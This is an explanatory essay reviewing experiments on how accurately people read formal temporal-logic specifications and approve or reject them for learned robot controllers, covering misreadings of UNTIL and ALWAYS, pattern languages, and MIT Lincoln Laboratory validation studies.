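# How reliably people can check learned controllers against formal specifications

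## What a person checks when reviewing a learned controller

A learned controller is a trained policy that maps what a machine senses to what it does. Engineers train such controllers for robot arms, drones, legged robots and cars, either from recorded demonstrations or by letting the machine act and rewarding good results. Before a controller operates near people, somebody has to decide whether its behaviour is acceptable. One proposed safeguard is a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can decide whether a given run satisfies it. A person reads the specification and approves or rejects it. Only a few small experiments have measured how often people make that decision correctly, and their results depend heavily on exactly what the person had to judge.

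Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, trained a small learned controller for the TurtleBot3, a low-cost wheeled robot. At each step the controller receives 24 laser distance readings, the heading and the distance to a goal, and it picks one of five turning rates while the forward speed stays constant. Training rewarded the robot for facing the goal, penalised it for coming close to obstacles, and ended each attempt with a large reward or penalty. The controller learned how to respond to situations such as a wall on its left from this training, not from hand-written rules.

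Such training normally produces a neural network. A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but that program looks much the same for a safe controller and a dangerous one, because the difference is in the network's numerical weights. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) point out in *STL* that these numbers have no meaning attached to them, or lose it quickly away from the network's inputs and outputs. Watching the controller do well is also limited evidence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, reports that learned controllers generalise poorly to conditions outside their training and can fail on maliciously altered inputs. An outside regulator may not have access to the weights, so Sakano and colleagues treat the controller as a closed box and judge only its recorded runs.

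### Where the specification comes from

Researchers bring specifications into this picture at three different points, and the point matters for what an approval covers.

A program can learn the specification from examples of the controller's behaviour. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, recorded 500 runs of a trained controller and 500 runs in which the robot moved at random, then fitted a formula that tells the two sets apart. For a robot that had to reach a goal while another agent chased it, seven of ten fits produced the same readable rule, which was to eventually reach the goal and never touch the chaser. The fitted formulas classified about 97% of runs correctly. In a second task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. All ten fits agreed on a formula,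 but it left out the condition about the gripper touching the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suspect that the recorded runs contained too few such contacts. A person who trusted the formula because all ten fits agreed would have approved a description with a safety condition missing.

The specification can also be written first and used to constrain planning or training. In one driving system that Manganaris and colleagues describe, a planner optimises the car's next moves subject to a ranked list of formulas, and learns from expert drivers how strictly to follow each one. In other systems, the formula supplies the reward during training. Any mistake in the formula then carries over into the controller. Most of these methods encourage compliance without guaranteeing it, so the finished controller may violate even a correct specification.

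A reviewer can also check recorded runs against the specification. Sakano and colleagues did this with a controller for a racing game and the rule that speed must stay below 90 km/h. Of 100 recorded runs, 30% satisfied the rule. After the designers changed the training reward and retrained the controller, 83% did. A second rule required the car to stay on the track or return within 60 time steps of leaving it. Retraining raised the share of runs that satisfied this rule from 8% to 99%, but the worst violation was as severe as before. People translated the rules from plain language into formulas by hand, and Sakano and colleagues list the ambiguity of that translation as one limit of their method. They also do not try to cover rare events that the recorded runs miss.

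Stronger tools try to prove that a controller satisfies a formula on every possible run. They need a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. The tools that accept the widest range of formulas usually also need that model divided into discrete states, and the number of states increases very rapidly as the problem grows.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

Most of the formulas people have had to check are in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over stated time intervals. STL extends linear temporal logic (LTL), an older language for the order of events over discrete steps. An STL formula uses operators to combine predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a number, as in "speed < 90". The table gives the part of the language needed later, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas. Its last column follows the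 definition in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023).

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness margin at time t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x > c | the quantity x exceeds c at t | x − c |
| x < c | the quantity x is below c at t | c − x |
| NOT φ | φ does not hold at t | the margin of φ with its sign flipped |
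| φ AND ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two margins |
| ALWAYS[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest margin of φ in that interval |
| EVENTUALLY[a,b] φ | φ holds at one time or more from t+a to t+b | the largest margin of φ in that interval |

OR and "if … then" can be defined from NOT and AND. The full language has one more operator, UNTIL, which requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Many papers write ALWAYS as G or □ and EVENTUALLY as F or ◇.

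The robustness margin measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Take the formula ALWAYS x < 5 and a run in which x peaks at 4.2. The margin at each moment is 5 − x, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these values, 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. If x had peaked at 5.3, the margin would be −0.3 and the run would violate the formula. The same calculation applies to the speed rule in the racing game, whose worst margin went from −12 before retraining to −10 after. By this definition, the top speeds in the worst runs were 102 km/h before retraining and 100 km/h after. Margins for different rules are not comparable, since one may be in metres and another in radians per second, so Sakano and colleagues interpret each rule's margin on its own scale.

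Nesting is where formulas become hard to follow, because each inner interval starts counting from a moment that the outer operator has picked. The TurtleBot's rule against long sharp turns is an example:

ALWAYS (if turn rate > 0.2, then EVENTUALLY[0,50] ALWAYS[0,5] turn rate ≤ 0.2)

If the robot turns sharply at step 100, a gentle stretch must begin by step 150 and continue for five more steps. The 50-step limit is counted from the sharp turn, and the five steps are counted from the start of the gentle stretch, so neither is counted from the start of the run.

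Siu and colleagues quote a formula from a paper on machine-learned rules as a "simple case". It has the form (A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C), where A is ALWAYS[470,491] z < 1.69, B is a lower bound on a velocity during steps 473 to 490, and C requires a coordinate to drop below 10.54 at some point between steps 473 and 491. This formula is short by the standards of the literature. Their harder example, a set of LTL rules for a robot's search game, runs over several lines.

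### Verification, validation and three jobs for a checker

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification captures the intent, which is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, take the distinction from the IEEE standard for software, which defines validation in terms of whether a product solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. Usage varies across robotics. Scher and colleagues, for instance, speak of validating a system against a safety property, which is verification in the IEEE sense.

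The second question matters because a system can pass every verification and still do harm. Hurley and colleagues quote the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Newer tools that let an AI model write the rules have the same problem. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, describes a monitoring system whose developers check that each machine-written rule runs, but not that it matches what the task requires.

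Human checkers have done three different tasks in studies, which are easy to confuse because all three end with the checker judging behaviour.

In trace matching, the checker receives a specification and a trajectory (a record of the system's states over one run) and judges whether the trajectory satisfies the specification. The answer follows from the semantics in the table above, regardless of intent, and a small program called a runtime monitor computes it without error if the recorded states are accurate.

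In specification validation, the checker sees a specification and a situation but no trajectory. The specification is sound if it can be met and every trajectory that satisfies it fulfils the intent; otherwise it is faulty. The checker must therefore consider all the trajectories that the specification permits, including ones that would make no sense for a robot to take. Siu and colleagues argue that this is the more realistic task, because an operator is more likely to review a list of rules than to check many runs against a formula one by one.

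In outcome rating, the checker watches a live or recorded run and judges whether the behaviour was acceptable, without using the formula. The rating covers only the runs that somebody watched. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, participants read a task description, watch videos of four controllers in random order, and score each from 1 to 5 for how well it carries out the instruction and how well it moves. Wan and colleagues regard such human verdicts as the label closest to the intended task, though costly to collect and sometimes inconsistent.

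Once someone has written the intent in a formal language, a program can in principle do all three jobs. To validate a specification, it searches for a trajectory that satisfies the specification but violates the intent. If there is none, and at least one trajectory satisfies the specification, the specification is sound. To rate an outcome, the program tests the recorded states. Robot benchmarks already score success this way in simulation, where the exact position of every object is known. On a real robot, the program has to estimate those positions from sensor data.

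So people are indispensable only where the intent is not yet in writing. Hurley and colleagues mention "watch out for nearby cyclists" as an intent that resists formal statement. This puts experimenters in an awkward position. To mark a participant's answer right or wrong they need an objective answer, so they have to use an intent that a program could check, such as winning a simple game. Hurley and colleagues accept that their task is for this reason also a verification problem, and they defend it as an easy case: if people cannot validate a specification against so plain an intent, they are unlikely to do better with vaguer ones. That inference is reasonable but not airtight, because real reviewers know their own domain and might notice a missing cyclist sooner than a flaw in an unfamiliar grid game. (Having programs replace people where the intent is codified is one of the review procedures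 discussed later.)

### A faulty specification on a small grid

The following example is a reduced version of the game that Hurley and colleagues used. A robot starts at square (0,0) of a 5 by 5 grid and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. It wins if it reaches (4,4) within 30 steps. It loses if it runs out of time or comes within one square of a hazard at (2,2), counting diagonals. The nine squares from (1,1) to (3,3) are therefore deadly, and the sixteen squares along the edge are safe. A checker has to approve or reject this specification:

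EVENTUALLY[0,30] (at (4,4)) AND ALWAYS[0,30] NOT (at (2,2))

The specification looks sensible because it names the goal, the deadline and the hazard. A plan that satisfies it is also easy to find, since moving along the bottom edge to (4,0) and then up the side to (4,4) takes eight moves and meets every requirement.

The route (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) also satisfies the specification, because the robot arrives after eight moves and never stands on (2,2). But it loses at (2,1), which is next to the hazard. One such trajectory is enough to make the specification faulty. Of the 70 eight-move routes from corner to corner, 34 avoid (2,2) and so satisfy the specification, but only two of those 34 stay on the edge and win.

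A checker can correctly reject a specification after finding one losing trajectory that it permits, but to approve a sound one with good reason, the checker must show that it permits no losing trajectory, which no number of winning examples can do. A checker who stops at the first winning plan will approve the faulty specification above along with every sound one, so this shortcut feels reliable whenever most specifications are sound.

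The robustness margin doesn't protect against this error, because it measures how far a route is from violating the formula, and here the formula itself is wrong. Suppose the hazard clause required the distance to (2,2) to stay above 0. The losing route comes no nearer than one square, so it would satisfy that clause with a margin of 1, which looks comfortable.

Changing the second clause to forbid all nine deadly squares makes the specification sound. Cutting the deadline in the first clause from 30 steps to 7 makes the specification impossible to meet, because every route takes at least eight moves. Siu and colleagues had participants choose from three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification, and invalid because some permitted plan loses. A specification that forced the robot along the bottom edge and banned the equally good route up the left side would be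 stricter than necessary, but it would still count as sound because every plan it permits wins.

A program can check this instantly by searching all 25 × 31 × 2 × 2 = 3,100 combinations of the robot's square, the step number, whether the robot has already come too close to the hazard, and whether it has already reached the goal. A person has to look for a bad route by imagining the paths the robot could take.

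### The claim that formal specifications are interpretable

Many researchers who work with temporal logic believe that people are well suited to reviewing learned controllers with it, because it is both readable and exact. Manganaris and colleagues present formal methods as a promising way to turn learned controllers "from impressive but opaque models into transparent, reliable, and trustworthy solutions". Yuasa and colleagues describe their formulas as human-interpretable and argue that the alternatives fall short. Methods that highlight which inputs influenced a controller don't explain its behavior in language, and no program can formally verify the explanations that language models give.

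Papers that call formal specifications interpretable seldom define the term. Siu and colleagues infer from its usage that a formula is interpretable if its numbers refer to something definite, such as a speed or a distance, and it is not too long. Hurley and colleagues give a similar account and add that a formula can always be translated into ordinary language. Formulas do differ from neural networks in these ways, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough for validation. Drawing on work by Sanneman and Shah, Hurley and colleagues distinguish between perceiving what a system does, comprehending it, and predicting what it will do, and they argue that validation requires prediction. For example, a person may read "never at (2,2)" aloud correctly and still not foresee the robot at (2,1).

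The usual evidence for interpretability consists of properties of the formula, so it doesn't show whether people understand it. Yuasa and colleagues score their formulas on conciseness (few predicates), consistency (repeated fits give the same structure) and strictness (more ANDs, fewer ORs). A program can compute all three without a reader, and the paper leaves user studies to future work. One of their results suggests why testing with readers matters. Their most frequent formula for a capture-the-flag controller includes the condition that, at all times, either the blue agent is at the red flag or the red agent is not at the blue flag. The red flag looks out of place in a defensive rule. Yuasa and colleagues explain that it appears there because they gave the goal and constraint parts of every formula fixed, equal weights, which pushed some of the goal into the constraint. A reader who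 didn't know about the weights couldn't work this out from the formula.

Siu and colleagues checked how often anyone had tested on people the claim that formal specifications are interpretable to humans. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency", and found 38, of which 25 made the claim. They then scored each paper with a procedure adapted from an earlier audit of explainable-AI research by Miller and colleagues. Three of the 25 cited social-science work to support their approach to interpretability, but none of the three built the cited findings into their method. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications its method produced.

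The audit searched one database for one phrase and covered 25 papers, a small part of the temporal-logic literature, so it could have missed a user study published under other keywords. It shows only that the claim had gone untested in these papers, not that it is false. Siu and colleagues then tested the claim themselves, and their participants judged 45% of specifications correctly.

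## How well people read temporal logic and other formal specifications

A low score like the one Siu and colleagues measured could mean that people misread the formulas, or that they read them correctly but missed the trajectory that breaks the intent. Software researchers have studied reading separately since the 1990s, mostly outside robotics and often through trace matching. People do well on some formulas and worse than chance on others. Many of their errors are shared because readers bring the same habits from English and programming.

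### Students and researchers reading linear temporal logic

In the most detailed study, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) spent two years investigating how commonly people misunderstand linear temporal logic (LTL). The study began after a roboticist introducing LTL at a research colloquium got part of it wrong and nobody noticed, although the audience had some knowledge of the logic. Two of the listeners wondered how common such misunderstandings were.

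Participants did three tasks. They translated LTL formulas into English, which is close to what a reviewer does, and English sentences into LTL, which is what someone writing a specification does. They also did trace matching on short runs. Because LTL describes endless runs, each run had four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever.

The study had four rounds:

- In spring 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote translation questions for each other and answered them, after only two lectures on LTL. Their roughly 1,800 answers gave the researchers a list of 15 suspected misconceptions to test.
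- In spring 2021, 57 students in the next run of the course answered 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They had had four lectures, a lab session and two assignments.
- In summer 2021, 29 researchers answered nine questions each, drawn at random from the same pool. All had met LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods.
- In spring 2022, 11 more students answered 19 questions about a robotic locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud, so that Greenman and colleagues could tell a slip from a wrong idea.

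| Participants | Wrong, LTL to English | Wrong, English to LTL | Trace answers showing a misconception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% | 64 of 513 (12%) |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% | 4 of 116 (3%) |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% | 14 of 99 (14%) |

The last column totals the answers that Greenman and colleagues matched to a particular misconception, so it excludes any wrong answers that fitted none of their labels.

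Everyone read formulas better than they wrote them. That suits a safeguard in which one person writes and another reviews, but the reviewer should expect many faulty formulas, since students got almost half of theirs wrong and researchers more than a quarter. These figures make the writers look somewhat worse than they are. Eighteen of the students' formulas in 2021 were correct for a different, reasonable reading of the English, such as taking "will turn on" to mean a switch from off to on. The students were also told to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas in practice they could have used a tool to test the meaning.

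The reading scores, on the other hand, may overstate how well participants understood the formulas. A participant can translate "Red UNTIL Green" as "red is on until green is on" without showing what they take "until" to mean. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions partly for this reason. The same problem affects the argument that formulas are interpretable because they can always be translated into ordinary language, since a reader can misunderstand the translation in the same way.

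### "Until" and the missing "always"

Participants had the most trouble with UNTIL. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a part and the specification is "gripper closed UNTIL over the bin". The formula requires the arm to be over the bin at some point and the gripper to be closed at every step before that. It doesn't restrict the gripper after that. Many participants missed the requirement that the arm reach the bin. Others thought the left-hand condition had to become false when the right-hand one became true, so the gripper would have to open.

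| Run | Correct verdict | Reader who thinks arrival is optional | Reader who thinks the gripper must open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper stays closed, but the arm stalls and never reaches the bin | violates | **satisfies** | violates |
| Arm reaches the bin at step 3 and the gripper stays closed forever | satisfies | satisfies | **violates** |
| Gripper opens at step 2, and the arm reaches the bin at step 3 | violates | violates | violates |

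The wrong verdicts are in bold. All three verdicts agree in the third run, so a test using only runs like it would find no misunderstanding. Greenman and colleagues similarly caution that small changes to their own traces might have changed the answers.

About half of the students in 2021 treated arrival as optional, as did 9 of the 11 in 2022 and two of the researchers. The mistake is understandable, because "until" in English often doesn't imply that the event will happen. In *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements*, Bögli, Rohani and colleagues describe how a logician translated 89 requirements from SpaceWire, a data-link standard for spacecraft, into temporal logic. One requirement forbids a device from sending data characters until it has received a flow-control token. The formula is ALWAYS (NOT send UNTIL token received). Under the standard definition of UNTIL, this also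 requires a token to arrive. A link that never receives a token, and so never sends anything, satisfies the English requirement but violates the formula.

The effect of a misreading on validation depends on whether it makes the formula seem looser or stricter than it is. Readers who think arrival is optional believe that the formula permits more runs than it does. In trace matching, they pass runs that they should fail. In validation, they are more likely to be too cautious and reject a sound specification because they think it lets the arm stall, though they could also miss that a specification is impossible to meet. Readers who think the gripper must open believe that the formula permits fewer runs than it does, so they may approve a faulty specification because they think it guarantees something it doesn't. This second kind of misreading is worse for a safety check. The two effects swap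 if the misread part of the formula is negated.

The most common error in writing was to leave out ALWAYS, and readers who mentally supply it make the dangerous kind of misreading. An LTL formula without ALWAYS in front applies only to the first moment of the run. For example, if the rule is "if a person is within one metre, then the robot is stopped at the next step" and nobody is that close when the robot starts, the formula holds whatever the robot does later. Greenman and colleagues tested people on a formula of the same form, "if the red light is on, it is on again three steps later". This formula accounted for most of the mistaken "always" readings among the researchers and the 2022 students, four in each group.

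When students translated English sentences into formulas in 2021, 47 of the 285 formulas were missing an ALWAYS somewhere, and every sentence drew at least one such formula. So a writer can leave out ALWAYS and a reviewer can read the formula as if it were there. They would then agree on a rule that isn't in the specification, and discussing the rule would not reveal the problem.

EVENTUALLY can refer to any time when its condition holds, but several participants assumed it meant the first such time. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, they wrote, in effect, EVENTUALLY (red is on, and from the next step it is ALWAYS off). This formula also accepts a light that goes on, off, on again and then off for good. Four of the researchers' formulas reflect the same assumption, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

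Another reading mistake closely resembles a failure of validation. Several participants translated the formula ALWAYS (if red is on, then it is off at the next step and on again at the step after) as "red blinks forever", but a run in which the red light never comes on also satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, in which people picture the obvious run and don't consider others. They think that asking for one satisfying run and one violating run might have prevented the mistake.

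### Specifications that look like English

If the symbols are the problem, specifications could use fixed English sentence patterns, each with an exact meaning. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL, such patterns, and a language for monitoring streams of events. In a separate experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had people write rules in all three notations. The rules written with patterns were the most often correct, though more advanced users did about as well with the event language as with patterns.

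But readers may also give an English sentence its ordinary meaning. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues measured how often the ordinary meaning matches the formal one. They studied HanforPL, a language of sentence templates for requirements, used mainly with automotive examples. Each template is defined by a formula, so a program can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies the sentence.

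Henkel and colleagues recruited participants from their contacts in universities and the car industry. Most were computer scientists or requirements engineers. Of the 37 who finished, the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the task. The other 36 each answered 68 yes-or-no questions about 17 templates, with four timing diagrams per template. A timing diagram shows when each condition, called R or S, is true or false over a few seconds. The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% correctly and the 10 with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

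Participants' accuracy varied widely around those averages, from 99% for "it is always the case that R holds" to 53% for the hardest template. The errors were concentrated on a few phrases.

| Phrase | What the formal meaning says | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R must change from false to true; being true at the start doesn't count | 11–17% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | S must hold immediately after the trigger | 42–53% |
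| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may hold at the same moment as R | 47–58% |
| "R holds after at most 2 seconds" | R must then stay true | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may hold without R | 61–64% |
| "R holds at least every 2 seconds" | gaps without R last at most 2 seconds | 83% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the figures near 50% may come from guesses or from a group split between two readings. The figures of 11–17% are too low to come from guessing. When R was true from the start of the diagram, nearly everyone took it to have "become" true just before, as it would have in a real machine with a past. That is a sensible way to think about a robot, but it gives the wrong verdict here. This shared error also limits how much extra reviewers can help. If each of three independent reviewers has a 14% chance of being right, a majority vote is right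 about 5% of the time.

In one case the language was inconsistent. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" means that R must stay true from then on, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", S only has to be true briefly. Henkel and colleagues found this oversight while preparing the survey and left it in to see whether it would affect the answers. When asked whether the condition has to last, participants scored 53% for the plain phrase and about 90% for the conditional one, so the natural reading is evidently that it doesn't have to. Henkel and colleagues propose adding "persistently" to the plain phrase.

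The overall scores probably understate how well people read ordinary requirements in this language, because many of the survey's questions tested phrases that the researchers already suspected people would misread. Participants did well on the templates that industry uses most. However, the survey used single letters where real requirements have longer expressions, so Henkel and colleagues expect that accuracy in practice could be much lower.

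Henkel, Hauff and colleagues later repeated the survey with more people and tested reworded templates in a classroom. In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language* (2024), they report large improvements for several templates, but some of the new wording introduced other, less serious ambiguities. Greenman and colleagues also found a problem with wording. Their students' software used "after" to name the next-state operator, and some students wrote it between two conditions, as in English. The software accepted the result as a different formula from the one they meant. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help.

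### "If", and what the specification leaves out

In Henkel and colleagues' survey, 36% of participants thought that "if R holds, then S holds as well" means S cannot hold without R. A quarter of them made this error on both questions that tested it. Researchers found the same error long ago with conditionals in everyday language, and it was among the first things anyone tested with formal specifications.

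The early experiments used Z, a notation based on sets and logic that describes how operations change a system's state. Z lacks temporal logic's ALWAYS and UNTIL, but it shares AND, OR, NOT and "if … then". Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, reported that people make many of the same wrong inferences when the logic is explicit as they do from ordinary sentences. The same group then ran four larger experiments with 120 people in total. All of them knew some Z, and 110 had studied formal logic.

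Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot's *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* describes the experiment on conditionals in most detail. In one task, a nuclear reactor's control program follows the rule that if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the reported status is not OK. Participants were told that the status is not OK and asked what follows about the cooler. The correct answer is nothing, because the rule doesn't say that heat is the only cause of a bad status. On tasks of this type, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. When they only had to reason from the "if" part of a rule to the "then" part, 98% were right.

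(Vinter and colleagues list 85% correct for the reactor type of task overall and 73% for its mirror image, in which people conclude from a normal temperature that the status must be OK. They have probably swapped these two figures, since their text and their statistical model both make the reactor type harder.)

Participants did better on conditionals when the specification was about reactors and libraries than when it was about colours and shapes (90% against 79%). In the other experiments, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks, so the results don't consistently favour meaningful names. Familiar content probably helps when the right answer matches what people already expect and hurts when it doesn't.

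The order of a rule also seems to affect how well people reason from it. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model to their data and applied it to a missile specification with the rule "if the missile is not at the target, report a miss". A reader told that the report is a hit has to conclude that the missile is at the target. The model predicts that an expert would do this 96% of the time, and a novice reading a version with single-letter names about 60%. For the equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the missile is at the target", written with realistic names, the predictions rise to 99.5% for the expert and 97.1% for the novice. The model explains only 18% of the variation in the answers, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the exact percentages.

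Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, were more optimistic. They tested 25 students late in a course on Z, who answered 89% of questions correctly on mathematical symbols, 79% on implications and 63% on incomplete operations, whose descriptions don't cover everything that could happen. They concluded that Vinter and colleagues' findings "do not necessarily hold", because students understood simple implications well and struggled mainly when one implication contained another (66% correct). But their 79% on implications equals what Vinter and colleagues found with abstract material. The two groups disagree mostly about whether one wrong answer in five is a lot, and I think it clearly is for someone approving a safety rule.

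The 63% is the most relevant of the three figures to learned controllers. In a programming language, a variable that a statement doesn't mention keeps its value. In Z, if an operation may change the state, a variable that its description doesn't mention may take any value afterwards. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students read the specifications as if they were programs. Some students in the LTL study similarly assumed that lights and locomotive doors don't change unless the formula specifies a change.

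As in Z, a robot specification permits anything it doesn't rule out. The block-pushing formula from earlier left out the obstacle condition, so it permits the gripper to touch the obstacle. A reader who assumes otherwise will again think that the specification permits fewer runs than it does, which makes approval more likely.

### From one run to all of them

All of these results come from people who were doing an easier task than validation and were better prepared than many reviewers would be. Greenman and colleagues' participants had all taken classes in LTL or met it in research. In the Freiburg survey, 30 of the 36 people rated their experience of formal logic at 3 or more out of 5. That rating predicted scores well (a correlation of 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering did not. Only six people had little or no training in logic. On each of the two questions about S holding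 without R, one of the six answered correctly, compared with about 70% of the others. Six people are far too few for an estimate, but the gap gives no reason to assume an untrained operator or regulator would do as well as the average participant.

The formulas were also short. Most of the LTL test used four temporal operators or fewer and one to three lights. Some of the SpaceWire requirements need only a single ALWAYS, but one about acknowledging interrupts uses six temporal operators, several of them nested. A specification also usually contains more than one formula. If a reader understands each formula correctly 85% of the time, as the researchers did in the LTL study, and the errors are independent, they will read a whole five-formula specification correctly 44% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since someone who misreads one UNTIL will probably misread the next,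 and a misreading doesn't always change the verdict. Still, modest error rates on single formulas could account for much of the failure on whole specifications.

Reviewers might do better in practice, where they can have help that the tests excluded. Someone thinking about a real robot may notice an absurd consequence that they would miss in a formula about coloured lights, and they could use software to try examples. Greenman and colleagues point out that such tools won't catch every mistake, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way.

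The bigger difference is that the experimenter supplies the run in the trace-matching and timing-diagram tasks. A perfect reader of the earlier grid specification would recognise the losing route through (2,1) if shown it, but in validation nobody shows it to them.

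## How accurately people approve or reject a specification

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how often people correctly approve or reject a specification without being shown a run that breaks it. Participants were right 45% of the time in the 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues and 65% of the time in the 2024 follow-up by Hurley and colleagues. Interpreting either figure requires knowing what a careless checker would have scored and which kind of mistake participants made.

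### Two kinds of mistake

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The miss rate is the share of faulty specifications that a checker approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound specifications that a checker rejects. A miss can put a dangerous controller into use, while a false rejection wastes time because somebody has to re-examine a sound specification.

The table shows four imaginary checkers who each review 50 sound and 50 faulty specifications.

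| Checker | Sound ones approved | Faulty ones approved | Accuracy | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Lenient | 45 | 30 | 65% | 60% | 10% |
| Strict | 20 | 5 | 65% | 10% | 60% |

The lenient and strict checkers are equally accurate, but the lenient one approves six times as many faulty specifications. A person can also reach 50% accuracy on this task without reading anything.

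Accuracy depends on the mix of cases too. If s is the share of specifications that are sound, then

accuracy = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − miss rate)

With 90 sound specifications and 10 faulty ones, the lenient checker's accuracy would rise to 85% and the strict checker's would fall to 45%, although neither would have changed how they judge. So an accuracy figure from an experiment holds only for that experiment's mix of sound and faulty specifications.

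### The capture-the-flag experiment of 2023

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others by email from formal-methods research groups they were not affiliated with. Participants first learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, read an explanation of STL notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

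Each case consisted of a map and a specification that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved and were absent from some maps. The participant answered "valid" or chose one of two kinds of "invalid" (no possible plan, or a permitted plan that loses). The specification appeared as a formula, indented English or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy.

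The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph of text. Participants received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer, and the most accurate could earn another $25.

Participants scored an average of 13.6 out of 30, or 45%. This was clearly better than picking one of the three answers at random, which would give about 10, or 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were sound, so answering "valid" every time would give about 15, or 50%. The participants' average was lower than that, but individual scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

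However, participants who rejected a faulty specification for the wrong reason got no credit in the 45% score, though in practice the rejection would have kept that specification out of use. If the researchers had scored only the decision to approve or reject, the result would have been at least 45% and probably higher.

### The 2024 experiment, and why 65% is not progress

Hurley and colleagues used a simpler game. The 5 by 5 grid described earlier is a reduced version of it. Its hazards were motionless red players that could tag the blue agent. The 55 participants, mostly from the same volunteer pool, each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Some also had to draw example routes before answering, which didn't significantly change accuracy.

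Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for chance. The difference was statistically significant both for people who drew routes and for those who didn't. But Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most real uses of automation.

The 65% doesn't include everyone who took part. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who they judged had given up. In the group that drew no routes, this meant spending less than a minute per question on average. The criteria for the others were less than two minutes per question, several nonsensical routes, or repeated use of a "give up" option. Four more people, who thought aloud as they worked, were not part of the main analysis either. That leaves 43 people. (One of the published statistical tests implies 45, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

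The two experiments differed in almost every respect that affects the score, so their results of 45% and 65% don't necessarily show an improvement.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible answers | three | two |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Task in the game | fetch a flag and return it | reach a target in 30 steps |
| Wording | formula, English text or decision tree | operators as words, such as ALWAYS |
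| Length of specification | 17–49 symbols | 43–97 symbols |
| Specifications that no plan can satisfy | some | none |
| Pay per correct answer | $0.67 | $2 |
| People excluded for giving up | none reported | eight |

Suppose participants knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random. To score 45% with three possible answers, they would have to know 17.5% of them. With only two possible answers, the same people would score 59%. The change in answer options could therefore account for about 14 of the 20 percentage points without any difference in skill. This is a rough estimate, because people don't guess evenly between the options.

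The exclusions probably matter less. If the eight people who gave up had scored 50%, including them would have lowered the average from 65% to about 63%. The effect of the other differences is harder to estimate. The 2024 specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, but the game was simpler and the pay was better.

It is also unclear how the 2024 participants compare with someone who approves everything, because the paper itself does not state how many of the ten specifications were sound. Approving everything would score 50% only if five were sound.

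### Whether people lean towards approval

Siu and colleagues found that participants usually judged sound specifications correctly (d = 0.82) but usually misjudged faulty ones, which let blue lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d here is the difference between the average numbers of right and wrong answers, divided by a measure of how much individual results vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues interpret this pattern as an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a specification whether or not it is sound.

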